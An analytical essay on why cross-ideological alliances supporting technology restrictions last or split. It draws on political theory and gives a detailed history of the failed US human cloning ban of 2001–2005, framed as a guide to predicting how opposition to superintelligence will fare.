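# Why unlikely alliances behind technology restrictions last or split, and what that predicts for opposition to superintelligence

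## What is an unlikely alliance, and what should make one last?

On 31 July 2001 the United States House of Representatives voted by 265 to 162 to make human cloning a crime. Two men who agreed on very little else both voted for the ban, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record (2001). Bernie Sanders was an independent from Vermont who described himself as a socialist, and Tom DeLay of Texas was the conservative Republican whip. In the hour before, both had voted against two milder versions. One would have outlawed making cloned babies but let scientists clone embryos for research, and the other would have exempted work on medical treatments. Most Democrats opposed the ban, according to Fox News' *Biotechnology Debates Reveal Political Fault Lines*.

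The Foresight Institute's *U.S. House votes to ban all forms of human cloning* (2001) quotes DeLay telling the House that cloning was "no better than medical strip mining", a phrase an environmentalist might have chosen. A column on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic engineering, counted the pairing among the year's "most interesting and unexpected alliances". The columnist added that supporting a strong ban required conservatives to oppose biotechnology companies and go against their own dislike of regulating business.

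The same pairing existed outside Congress. Abate (2001), in *Odd-Couple Pairing in US Cloning Debate*, described abortion-rights activists and anti-abortion Republicans who all saw cloning as a first step towards designer babies. The feminists among them feared a trade in women's eggs and wombs, while the abortion opponents had religious objections. The following February, Weiss (2002), in *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows*, also included environmental groups in the alliance.

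An unlikely alliance is a set of groups that work for the same restriction on a technology but oppose each other on other important matters. The groups do not have to share meetings, staff or letterhead, and many have shared none of these. The groups behind Sanders and DeLay would qualify even if the two men had never discussed cloning.

Four technologies have drawn alliances of this kind for long enough to show how they turn out.

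- **Human cloning** means making an embryo with the same nuclear DNA as an existing person, either to produce a baby (reproductive cloning) or to supply embryos for research (research cloning). It became a political question in 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep.
- **Heritable gene editing** changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. Religious bodies, disability-rights advocates and many geneticists have opposed its use to make babies, which the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done.
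- **Antipersonnel landmines** are explosives that their victims set off, often years after the fighting has stopped. Aid workers, peace groups and some retired generals campaigned against them, and in 1997 governments agreed on a treaty banning them.
- **Genetically modified crops** carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered in the laboratory, for instance so that the plant survives a weedkiller. Farmers began to plant them widely in 1996, against the opposition of environmentalists, organic growers, consumer groups and defenders of traditional farming.

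A similar mix of left and right, religious and secular people now opposes superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The older campaigns are the nearest thing to evidence on how long such an alliance lasts and what it can win.

### Four outcomes

People who ask whether an alliance "worked" may mean any of four things: that the groups kept cooperating, that they kept making the same demand (the specific rule they ask for), that a legislature or treaty conference adopted that rule, or that the rule lasted after it was adopted.

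Allies can agree on a demand without getting it adopted, and a rule can last after the alliance behind it ends. The 2001 cloning vote is an example of the first, since ProPublica's history of the bill ends with it on the Senate's calendar. The second happened after American environmentalists and car manufacturers both backed a federal rule, around 2000, to cut the sulphur in petrol, over the objections of oil refiners. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) reports that after the Clinton administration issued the rule, nobody made a serious attempt in Congress to repeal it, and the next administration extended it to diesel. The lobbying more or less stopped, and environmentalists and car makers could go back to fighting each other without endangering the rule.

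An alliance's durability is how long its members keep working for the same demand, and it has to be measured separately from the durability of the restriction. Former allies may quarrel without weakening a law already in force, and allies may cooperate for years without producing anything binding. Most of the theories that follow explain only one of these outcomes, which is one reason they can seem to contradict each other when they do not.

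### Agreeing on the rule without agreeing on the reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked how judges who disagree about the foundations of law still manage to decide cases together. Sunstein argued that they agree on the result and on a modest, low-level explanation for it, and leave the deeper principle alone. When an abstraction divides them, they become more specific. Sunstein thought this habit helped keep society stable and let people who differ show each other respect. Sunstein's Tanner lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extended the idea from law to democratic discussion, and opened with a passage from John Stuart Mill on how people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary ends.

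In technology, for example, a Catholic bishop and a feminist health campaigner can both support the sentence "nobody may clone a human embryo" without accepting each other's view of what an embryo is. Their agreement survives because nobody asks them to settle that question. It is vulnerable to any new question that the sentence does not answer, such as whether to permit research on embryos left over from fertility treatment. To answer that, the bishop and the campaigner have to return to their reasons for opposing cloning, which lead them to different answers.

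Sunstein's later paper, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), complicates this by distinguishing agreement on particular practices from agreement on abstract formulas such as freedom of speech, which people can all endorse while meaning different things by them. Campaigns against technologies use both particulars, such as "no cloned embryos", and formulas, such as "human dignity". An alliance that has agreed only on a formula may still have its hardest argument ahead, because someone must eventually write the rule.

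In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls set a more demanding standard for stable agreement. He contrasted two ways in which people with incompatible religions and philosophies might live under common terms. One is a modus vivendi, a truce that each party keeps only while it lacks the strength to do better. The other is an overlapping consensus, in which each party affirms the same principles as morally right, for reasons drawn from its own outlook. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power that would end a truce, because a party that grows stronger still believes in the principles.

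Rawls and Sunstein both allow people to disagree about foundations, but they differ over how much else people must share. Sunstein thinks a shared ruling can be enough, while Rawls wants shared principles, which people can apply to cases nobody foresaw. For an alliance against a technology, this difference matters when the technology changes and when one partner comes to power. On Sunstein's account, we should expect the alliance to do best if its members keep to the particular rule and don't explore their motives for supporting it. On Rawls's account, this alliance is a truce, and we should expect it to break once the stronger partner can get more by acting alone.

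Rawls and Sunstein were not writing about campaigns, and their ideas don't fully carry over. Rawls was concerned with the basic institutions of a just society, which people can hardly leave. Sunstein's judges sit on a panel and have to decide the case. A feminist group that dislikes its allies can leave a campaign, so shallow agreement may be less stable there than in a court.

### Moral and commercial backers

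A different approach is to ask who gains. In his short 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle used the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws removed their legal competition one day a week. Regulators were content too, since the laws were simple to administer.

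Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argued that lasting social regulation evolves when both kinds of group demand it. The moral party gives politicians a public reason to act and then monitors enforcement without the commercial party having to pay for it. The commercial party brings money and a steady interest in the details. The details matter because the two parties want slightly different things. A bootlegger wants a limit on Sunday sales, but an effective limit on Sunday drinking would ruin his business.

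Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power station to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule. So did interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because it removed the advantage of cleaner western coal. In the 1990s, limits on logging in federal forests protected the northern spotted owl and also raised the price of timber from private land. The timber company Weyerhaeuser reported quarterly earnings 81% higher than a year earlier.

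According to the 1983 article, such rules last because they come out of a political bargain that was hard to reach, and repeal would take something away from people who have already shown that they can organise. Outside changes usually undo these rules, whether a new technology, a shift in population or prices, or new information about who is paying. For example, microwave and satellite links weakened the case for AT&T's telephone monopoly. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to restrict a technology permanently, because the technology keeps changing.

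If Yandle is right, restrictions with a commercial beneficiary should outlast those that rest on conviction alone. The evidence for this is thinner than the theory's fame suggests. Yandle collected examples that fit and wrote that, once one knows the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork". But almost any rule makes somebody richer, so a fair test must also include rules without bootleggers. Susan Dudley, a former federal regulator, reviewed the theory against her own experience in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). She also found the pattern everywhere, but noted that the moral arguments that win vary a great deal from one administration to the next. The moral half of the partnership may therefore be less reliable than the commercial half.

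### Why partners drift apart

Yandle's partners do not need to like each other or even meet. Political scientists and sociologists who study cooperation have mostly been more pessimistic about whether people with opposed convictions can work together.

Paul Sabatier, who set out the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s, sorted political beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs concern basic values and human nature, such as what gives a life its worth. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole field, such as the proper role of the state in medicine. Secondary beliefs cover details such as budgets and methods of enforcement. People revise secondary beliefs fairly readily, policy core beliefs seldom, and deep core beliefs almost never. Lasting coalitions form among people who share policy core beliefs, and in a mature dispute the allies and opponents tend to stay the same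 for a decade or so. People with different policy core beliefs can form tactical partnerships, but these rest on secondary beliefs, which people give up first.

Whether an alliance lasts should therefore depend partly on what it demands. A narrow demand covers only what every member already opposes, so members don't have to discuss their deeper beliefs. A package demand bundles several goals, some of which matter only to some members, and sooner or later it forces a member to campaign for something its own supporters reject. One weakness of Sabatier's scheme, however, is that shared beliefs can be hard to classify. Two groups that both object to treating human life as a product might share a policy core belief or only a slogan, and an observer who already knows whether they split will be tempted to choose the classification that fits the outcome.

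*Rethinking Coalitions*, by the sociologist Nancy Whittier, is the closest study of an actual unlikely alliance. It covers opposition to pornography in the United States in the 1980s, when radical feminists and religious conservatives both wanted to get rid of it and commentators commonly described them as a coalition. Whittier went through congressional hearings, court briefs and the organisations' papers, and found very little that amounted to a coalition. The two movements held separate protests. In 1983 the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted a city ordinance that treated pornography as a violation of women's civil rights. Feminists campaigned for it in Minneapolis, where the mayor vetoed it. In Indianapolis, a few months later, conservatives did the campaigning, and MacKinnon, the only feminist involved, worked mostly behind the scenes. Her partner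 on the city council, the Republican Beulah Coughenour, called working with radical feminists "very dangerous."

Whittier calls such partners "collaborative adversarial movements" because they share a goal but remain opponents in general, and cooperate partially or covertly if at all. The danger that Coughenour felt is central to the explanation. Adversaries who appear together risk losing the trust of their own side, while ordinary coalition partners risk little. Adversaries therefore keep their distance, which prevents them from building common organisations or a common argument. In the pornography case, many feminists turned against the campaigners, partly for associating with opponents.

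When the courts struck down the Indianapolis ordinance, the two movements lost the one rule they both supported. Conservatives went back to obscenity and zoning law, which the feminists opposed. In eight Supreme Court cases on pornography between 1981 and 1991, Whittier counted eleven briefs from religious conservative organisations in favour of tougher measures and none from antipornography feminists. The partners had also been unequal from the start. Each movement sent thirteen witnesses to Congress in that decade, but twelve of the conservatives spoke for organisations and only four of the feminists did. Conservatives also had better connections in the government, and policy moved closer to what they wanted. Whittier expects such relationships to be unstable in general, to last longest where the issue stays unresolved, and to produce results that favour the stronger partner.

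*The Violence Against Women Act and Ambivalent Alliances*, a chapter in her 2018 book, describes a much longer-lasting alliance between many of the same antagonists. Feminist organisations wanted to reduce the systematic victimisation of women, and conservatives in Congress wanted to be tough on crime. Testimony described violence against women as a gendered crime, in terms that each side could interpret in its own way, and the law passed in 1994. Congress renewed it in 2000, 2005 and 2013. It then expired in December 2018, and Smith College's *Prof. Whittier* (2019) reports her view at the time that the alliance might be breaking down as politics polarised. Congress did renew the law in 2022. The comparison partly supports Sunstein, because the alliance around one text that people could support for different reasons lasted for decades, while the alliance around a shared hatred of pornography,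 with rival texts, did not. But the partners were not quite the same, since the conservatives in the later case were mainly elected officials, and conservative activists outside government opposed the law.

Some pro-choice opponents of cloning also wanted to distance themselves from their conservative allies. The Center for Genetics and Society's *"Strange Bedfellows" and Beyond* (2002) criticized press reports on the "odd coalition" for failing to explain how much the two groups' concerns differed. A group that separates its reasons from its ally's in this way is managing the risk to its reputation that Whittier describes.

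The way an alliance is organised may help it last. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, studied attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization. Their comparison has an advantage over Yandle's because it includes attempts that failed. They found that common interests and a shared description of the problem were necessary but not sufficient. The groups also had to expect to gain from pooling resources, convince each other that they would deliver what they had pledged, and have a way to settle the inevitable disputes. Many of these were event coalitions, which form for one protest and then dissolve. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social Movement Coalitions*, place event coalitions at one end of a range, with formal, named alliances that work together for years at the other.

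On this view, many signatures on a statement are a poor sign that an alliance will last, because signing commits nobody to anything further. Staff, money and an agreed procedure for disputes are better signs. So is a broker, meaning a person or organisation that several camps trust and that brings them together. Whittier points out that MacKinnon and Coughenour were not brokers in this sense, because neither had ties to both sides beforehand. It is hard to tell cause from effect, though. Groups that expect to get along are the most willing to set up a joint office, so the office may be as much a result of a durable alliance as a cause of it.

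### The weight of the status quo

Apart from the alliance and its motives, the rule itself faces a more general obstacle, which Baumgartner and colleagues have measured better than anyone else. They argued that most research on lobbying relies on dramatic cases, so they wanted an ordinary sample. They drew organisations at random from the disclosure reports that American lobbyists must file, giving more active organisations a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

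Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on six in ten after four. Over the four years, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. The people who wanted change tended to lose, even though they outnumbered their opponents and often worked harder.

Part of the reason is that people who oppose a change almost always want the same outcome, which is to leave things as they are, while people who want change can want different changes. The researchers counted everyone who sought the same outcome as one side, whether or not they coordinated, and found 214 sides across the 98 issues. On 22 of those issues, people who wanted change worked against each other. An unlikely alliance that seeks a new restriction risks the same conflict, because its members have different reasons for wanting one and so, very often, want different rules. An alliance that only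 wants to block something can leave those differences unexplored.

The number of advocates on a side was only weakly related to its success, as was the number of famous lobbying organisations, and neither relation was statistically significant. The position of the president's administration mattered far more. In the study's model, the status quo had an 88% chance of still being in place after two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. The study counted allies but did not measure how much they differed, so it does not settle whether unlikely partners carry special weight with legislators. It does cast doubt on the common assumption that a longer and more varied list of supporters in itself makes a law more likely.

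The status quo is what happens if nobody acts. Most new technologies are allowed by default, so a campaign to restrict one has to argue for change. Once the restriction is law, its supporters have the advantage, and those who want the technology have to do the persuading. A ban has no end date, so it stays in force if nobody acts. A moratorium ends at a set time or when set conditions are met. If it expires on a fixed date, its supporters may have to win again, as supporters of the Violence Against Women Act have had to do at each renewal.

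The finding also means that Yandle's theory needs stronger evidence. If most policies stay in place whoever supports them, the survival of a restriction with commercial backers shows little by itself. Restrictions that survived without such backers, or fell despite having them, are more informative. The American figures may not apply elsewhere, because the sample covers one national government over a few years and leans towards matters before Congress, whereas treaties and European food law have their own procedures and defaults.

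### Rival predictions

The theories disagree at five points where the history of the four technologies can tell between them.

- **Reasons.** Sunstein's account favours alliances that settle on a specific rule and leave their motives alone. Rawls's implies that these will break when the technology changes or one partner gains power, and that only agreement on principles will survive.
- **Money.** If Yandle is right, restrictions that profit some industry will outlast purely moral ones. If the status quo does most of the work, both kinds will last about equally well once they are law.
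- **Time.** Sabatier's framework implies that opponents with different deep beliefs will return to their usual sides, sooner under a package demand than under a narrow one. Levi and Murphy's findings suggest that firm commitments and a way to settle disputes can delay this.
- **Distance.** Whittier's work implies that adversaries can cooperate only while they keep apart, and that the stronger partner will get its version of the rule. A theory based on organisation predicts the longest life for partners who build something together.
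- **Default.** Baumgartner and colleagues' results imply that a broad alliance will defend an existing restriction much better than it can pass a new one. If breadth itself persuades governments, the broadest alliances should win new rules too.

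## Why did left and right fail to ban human cloning in the United States?

The ban that Sanders and DeLay both voted for in July 2001 never became law. One common explanation is that abortion divided its supporters, because groups that disagree about what an embryo is could hardly stay allied on a question about embryos. A simpler explanation is that the ban never had enough votes in the Senate, whether or not its supporters stayed united. Choosing between these explanations requires some biology, because much of the trouble came from a laboratory technique with two uses.

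### One technique, two uses

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. If this works, the egg begins to divide as if a sperm had fertilised it, and becomes an embryo with the donor's nuclear DNA. Biologists call the technique somatic cell nuclear transfer. The Scottish team that made Dolly took the nucleus from a ewe's mammary gland cell, and got one lamb from 277 cloned embryos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning*.

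The procedure up to this point is the same whether the scientist wants a baby or stem cells. To produce a baby, the scientist transfers the embryo to a womb. For stem cells, the scientist keeps the embryo in a dish for several days, then destroys it to remove the cells inside and grow them. Those cells can turn into any tissue in the body. Researchers hoped to make tissue that carried a patient's own DNA, so the patient's immune system would not reject it. In 2001 nobody had yet done this with human cells.

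A legislature can therefore ban cloning at either of two steps. It can forbid scientists to make the embryo, which stops both uses, or forbid them to put it in a womb, which stops only the births. Supporters of the wider ban thought the narrower one would fail in practice. According to BioCentury's *Broad anti-cloning bill introduced*, they wrote in their bill that once laboratories had cloned embryos, transferring one would be simple and would happen in the privacy of a doctor's office.

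Abortion opponents had another objection to the narrower ban. If nobody may implant a cloned embryo, scientists can only freeze it for ever or destroy it, so Douglas Johnson, the legislative director of the National Right to Life Committee, the largest American anti-abortion group, said that such a law would create "a legal duty to kill". The committee's *Senate Girds for Historic Debate on Human Embryo Farms* (2002) calls these "clone and kill" bills. Some of the firmest opponents of cloning therefore considered a law against cloned babies alone worse than no law, even though nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloned babies.

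### The Weldon bill in the House

Congress had already failed once to ban human cloning, in February 1998. Republican senators proposed to outlaw cloning human embryos for any purpose, while the Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy proposed to outlaw only cloning to produce a baby. Abortion opponents and religious conservatives supported the Republican bill, and biotechnology companies and medical researchers supported the Democratic one. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Federal Policies on Cloning*, no other groups played a visible part. The Republicans needed 60 votes to end the debate and got 42, all from opponents of abortion. The biotechnology industry then did nothing to help pass the Democratic bill, despite its official support. Kennedy had told the Senate that there was "absolutely no need to act tomorrow", since no reputable scientist wanted to clone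 a person.

That argument became harder to make in the winter of 2000 to 2001, when two teams announced that they would try to clone a human. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, then introduced the bill that the House passed in July 2001. According to National Journal's *What Cloning Has Wrought* (2001), anyone who cloned a human embryo for any purpose would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $1 million penalty. The bill would also have banned imports of cloned embryos and products made from them. The main rival bill, by the Pennsylvania Republican James Greenwood, would have banned only the cloning of babies, for ten years, and required researchers who wanted to clone embryos to notify the government.

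Two weeks before the vote, *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning* (Willing, 2001) reported that this time pro-choice activists were also lobbying for the total ban. The 265 votes in favour came from 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents. How many of these members supported abortion rights depends on the definition. The Center for Genetics and Society counted 12 liberal Democrats, eight of them with perfect pro-choice voting records. The highest count is 21 members of either party whose records were at least 75% pro-choice. It comes from *Strange Clonefellows*, published in the Washington Examiner by Wesley J. Smith, who campaigned against cloning.

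Without the left's lobbying, the bill would still have passed by 244 to 183 even if all 21 had voted no. It would have failed if all 63 Democrats who supported it had opposed it, but most of them represented conservative southern and western districts or blue-collar ones in the north and east, and they probably needed no persuasion from feminists or environmentalists. The alliance made the victory wider and more surprising, but it probably did not decide the outcome.

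### Three groups and their reasons

By the following spring, the opponents of cloning had formed three groups, which coordinated through e-mail and small meetings. National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) describes the groups, and an earlier article by the same reporter, National Journal's *Lobbyists Line Up Over Cloning* (2001), gives some of their budgets.

The anti-abortion group, Americans to Ban Cloning, included the National Right to Life Committee and the conservative Family Research Council. Its members believed that a human embryo deserves the same protection as any other human being. They were well funded and well organised. National Right to Life alone spent $418,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2001, and devoted up to a third of its public policy budget that year to cloning and stem cells. In 1998, before there was any alliance, 42 senators voted to end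 debate, which gives some idea of how many votes this side could deliver by itself.

William Kristol, the editor of the conservative magazine *The Weekly Standard*, led the group Stop Human Cloning. Its backers included some scientists and patients who thought that stem cells from adults would produce cures sooner. They also warned that cloning research would threaten equality by making it easier to design babies. Kristol's related Bioethics Project had a budget of almost $50,000 in 2001, but an affiliate later spent more than $100,000 on television advertisements in North Dakota and Georgia, hoping to sway their Democratic senators.

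The third group supported abortion rights. It included the Center for Genetics and Society, led by Richard Hayes, and Andrew Kimbrell's International Center for Technology Assessment. Its allies included Friends of the Earth and Judy Norsigian, co-author of the feminist health manual *Our Bodies, Ourselves*. Hayes feared a "marketplace eugenics" in which rich parents would buy genetic advantages for their children. Norsigian worried about the women who would supply the eggs, and about the drugs doctors would give them to produce a dozen at a time. Friends of the Earth allotted up to $100,000 to human biotechnology, and Kimbrell's center about $180,000. Hayes admitted that these groups had only a handful of lobbyists, but *National Journal* credited the groups with winning over almost 20 pro-choice Democrats in the House.

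The left and right also wanted different restrictions. Americans to Ban Cloning and Kristol's group asked for a permanent ban on all cloned embryos. Hayes and Norsigian asked for a permanent ban on cloned babies but only a moratorium on cloning embryos for research, which Norsigian proposed should last five years. This difference was hardly noticeable while the Weldon bill was the only strong measure on offer.

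The anti-abortion groups understood that they were a handicap to their allies. One supporter of the ban told *National Journal* that "when the Religious Right comes out, Democrats get scared". By April 2002 National Right to Life was playing down its role in public, so that environmentalists and others on the left could approach liberal senators with arguments about nature and eugenics. Richard Doerflinger, who worked on the issue for the Catholic bishops, welcomed "a whole different mode of argument" that did not depend on pro-life arguments.

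Whittier found a similar distance between feminists and conservatives in the pornography campaigns, but the partners against cloning did not always keep their distance. In August 2001, *National Journal* called it unlikely that left and right would even stand near each other at a press conference. On 26 November, hours after the company Advanced Cell Technology made news by claiming to have cloned human embryos, activists from both sides of the abortion dispute stood with Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas to denounce it.

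### Patients, universities and companies

The supporters of research cloning were better organised. The Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research coordinated the lobbying of roughly 70 member associations, companies and universities. The Biotechnology Industry Organization spent $1.63 million on lobbying in the first half of 2001, almost four times as much as National Right to Life. That figure includes lobbying on patents, taxes and other issues, so it overstates its spending on cloning. Former senators from both parties also lobbied for research cloning, including Connie Mack, a Republican who had voted against abortion.

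Carl Feldbaum, the trade group's president, thought the patients' organisations were more influential than his own. The patients' groups had spent years building networks of families, doctors and celebrities, and many members of Congress had a relative with one of the diseases. Zell Miller, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said he supported research cloning because his son had diabetes and his mother had had Alzheimer's. Although the benefits were still hypothetical, the people who hoped for them could visit senators in person.

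Supporters of research cloning also depended on unlikely allies. Women's organisations that favoured the research tried to keep abortion out of the debate so that anti-abortion politicians could join them, according to Women's eNews' *Cloning Debate Splits Women's Health Movement* (2002). This seems to have helped. At the end of April 2002, Orrin Hatch of Utah, a leading Republican opponent of abortion, endorsed research cloning, arguing that life begins in the womb and "not in a petri dish", as The New York Times' *Key Republican Backs Cloning in Research* (2002) reported. Cloning thus divided both left and right, and the research coalition took more advantage of this in the Senate than its opponents did.

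### The progressives' two statements

In January 2002, the pro-choice opponents of cloning tried to show that they were more than a few lobbyists. Jeremy Rifkin, a longtime critic of biotechnology who had gathered religious leaders against engineering human genes in 1983, published a statement by 67 progressives supporting "legislation to prohibit the cloning of human embryos", whether for medical experiments or for birth. The Foundation on Economic Trends' *Anti-Cloning Initiative* lists the signers, who included the writers Naomi Klein and Norman Mailer and the historian Howard Zinn. They acknowledged that they might differ over "reproductive issues" and objected to a market in women's eggs, patents on embryos and commercial eugenics.

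That was nearly an incompletely theorised agreement in Sunstein's sense, but Rifkin hoped for more. In *Fusion Biopolitics*, published in The Nation, he argued that social conservatives and progressives both believed in the intrinsic value of life, unlike people who judged it by its usefulness, and that both would increasingly break with their usual allies. Rawls would have seen this as a claim that the two sides shared a principle. But they applied it very differently. Rifkin listed the rights of the unborn among the conservatives' causes, and the poor, women and animals among the left's.

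The agreement began to break down within weeks. When a reporter contacted the signers for *Sins of Petition*, an article in The American Prospect, Zinn asked for an explanation of the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing. The political scientist Benjamin Barber could not remember having signed. Quentin Young, a former president of the American Public Health Association, said he had misread the statement, and he had since signed a petition defending research cloning. *Sins of Petition* argued for research cloning and concentrated on the most embarrassing cases, and most of the signers did not recant in it. Still, several well-known people had plainly not understood that they were asking Congress to make a kind of medical research a crime.

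Norsigian, the sociologist Todd Gitlin and Michael Lerner, the editor of the magazine *Tikkun*, moved to a different statement, a letter that the Center for Genetics and Society sent to senators on 19 March with more than a hundred signatures. It called for a ban on cloned babies and a moratorium on cloned embryos for research. The signers presented this as a middle position that would leave time to look for alternatives and write regulations, but they set no end date. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Coalition Urges Ban on All Human Cloning*, a Boston Globe report, described the moratorium as "indefinite". Critics on the left saw little difference between the moratorium and Brownback's ban.

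One critic, a bioethicist in The Nation's *Attack of the Anti-Cloners*, called the progressives "scientifically befuddled". He argued that research would need thousands of eggs, not the billion one Christian group had estimated, and that women already sold eggs to infertile couples. He added that Congress could prevent the birth of cloned babies simply by outlawing the transfer of cloned embryos to a womb.

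The progressives replied that they wanted to regulate the research, not stop it permanently. Mark Helm of Friends of the Earth, whose father had Parkinson's disease, wrote that his group supported stem cell research and would lift the moratorium once strict regulation was in place. R. Alta Charo, a law professor who had served on President Clinton's bioethics commission, answered that the Food and Drug Administration already regulated much of this work and called the demand "disingenuous". The biologist Stuart Newman, who opposed cloning, pointed out that a year earlier Charo had called the law on cloning people "clear as mud". Friends of the Earth's *Chain of Washington Post Letters to the Editor on Human Cloning* contains the exchange. The Nation's *Send in the Clones…* argued that it would be politically risky for progressives to leave the subject to "the anti-choice crowd".

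Several signers were troubled most by who their allies were. Anti-abortion groups had lowered their profile to make the alliance easier for the left, but then made it harder by advertising it. National Right to Life had begun a campaign which mentioned that environmental and women's health organisations also supported Brownback's bill. In February it had named Friends of the Earth as a supporter, although Friends of the Earth was asking for a moratorium. The sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew from the March letter, saying that abortion opponents had misused it and so changed its political meaning. The philosopher Michael Walzer insisted that he had known what he was signing, but now felt that it "seemed to bring us too close" to Brownback.

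### Sixty votes

Brownback had introduced the Senate version of the Weldon bill, and he needed 60 votes because a determined minority of senators can prolong debate indefinitely. In December 2001 Republicans tried to attach a six-month moratorium on all human cloning to a bill on railway workers' pensions, along with a proposal to drill for oil in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Rick Santorum, a Republican senator, said the combination was meant to "pick up supporters" for both, according to California Healthline's *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January*. This package demand was especially unhelpful because environmentalists in the alliance could hardly ask a senator to vote for drilling in the Arctic. After Republican leaders saw that they could not reach 60 votes, senators voted 94 to 1 against ending debate on the combined proposal.

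Two rival bills dominated the spring. Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, a pro-choice Democrat who feared "the commodification of women's bodies", joined Brownback in sponsoring the total ban, and was the only Democratic senator to support it publicly. Kennedy and Feinstein, now joined by Hatch and the Republican Arlen Specter, sponsored the other bill, which set prison terms for trying to clone a baby but allowed embryo cloning for research, subject to ethics review. President Bush endorsed the total ban on 10 April, and 40 Nobel laureates came out against it (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

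By June senators were about evenly divided, with some 12 undecided, and the party leaders could not agree on the order of voting. Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, wanted to take Brownback's bill first, but Brownback refused. According to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans 'Appear Dead' in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*, he feared that if his bill failed, some of its supporters would vote for the Kennedy-Feinstein bill just to pass some restriction. He preferred no vote to one that might produce a ban only on cloning babies.

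Brownback lacked the votes, so he considered a two-year moratorium instead, Russo reported in *Cloning steps sideways*. This was close to what his allies on the left had been requesting all along. Hayes appealed for a compromise the same month in *Break the Cloning Deadlock* (2002). But defenders of the research thought even a temporary halt would drive scientists abroad or into other fields, and the Senate never voted on either bill. The President's Council on Bioethics recommended a four-year moratorium in July, again without result.

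### Did abortion split the alliance?

The dates suggest that the split did not cause the alliance to fail. Republicans found that they lacked 60 votes in December 2001, weeks before Rifkin's statement and months before anyone withdrew from it. Landrieu was still working with Brownback in June 2002. The progressives who changed their minds were mostly academics and writers, and they do not seem to have persuaded any senator to do the same.

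If the Senate divided evenly in June 2002 with 12 members undecided, each side had about 44 votes. Even with every undecided senator, Brownback would have had only about 56, short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Daschle's control of the timetable was therefore only part of the problem. Republicans took over the Senate in 2003 and the House passed Weldon's bill again that year, but the Senate still did not act, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*.

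Abortion does help explain why a ban lacked the votes. The Center for Genetics and Society, which was on the losing side, blamed both the abortion dispute and the biotechnology lobby. It argued that many supporters of abortion rights hesitated to criticise research cloning because they feared giving the embryo a higher moral status. The National Organization for Women, Planned Parenthood and the country's main abortion-rights lobby all stayed neutral. The dispute hurt the alliance mainly by limiting whom it could recruit. Hatch's case shows that abortion did not decide everyone's position, since sympathy for patients could outweigh it.

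Abortion explains much better why Congress did not at least ban cloned babies. In June 2007, when Democrats controlled the House, Diana DeGette of Colorado proposed such a ban. Virtually every member opposed cloned babies, according to Zwillich (2007), in *House Defeats Cloning Bill*, yet the bill lost by 204 votes to 213. ProPublica's *House Vote 439* shows 182 Republicans and 31 Democrats against it. Anti-abortion groups had opposed the bill because it left scientists free to create and destroy embryos. The Democrats had also brought it up under a fast procedure that required two-thirds of the votes, so a simple majority would not have passed it.

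Supporters of research cloning wanted to ban only the cloning of babies, while abortion opponents wanted to ban all human cloning. Each side preferred no law to the other's ban, which made the status quo very hard to change. *Case Overview, Human Cloning*, a summary on the website of Baumgartner's lobbying project, notes that research supporters were more content with the status quo than abortion opponents were, since Bush had promised to veto any bill that allowed some cloning. Hayes's group had perhaps the strongest interest in a compromise, since it wanted to outlaw cloning babies at once and only postpone research cloning, but it had very few lobbyists. The same disagreement was dividing governments at the United Nations.

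### Eggs and Proposition 71

The remaining cooperation between left and right moved to California. In November 2004 the state's voters approved Proposition 71, which committed $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research, including research on cloned embryos. It also added a right to derive stem cells by nuclear transfer to the state constitution. Opponents of research cloning in California now had to overturn a constitutional protection, whereas in Congress they had only needed to win a vote.

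Abortion opponents and pro-choice feminists campaigned together against the measure, and some kept working together afterwards. In December 2005, the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk was in disgrace for concealing that women had sold him eggs and that junior researchers had provided others. A conservative Christian columnist and the pro-choice feminist Tina Stevens responded with a joint newspaper article. In Christianity Today's *A Common Cause for Our Common Humanity* (2005), the columnist called their partnership the most tangible example of its kind. He was an enthusiastic participant, so his belief that "something big" had begun to shift deserves some skepticism.

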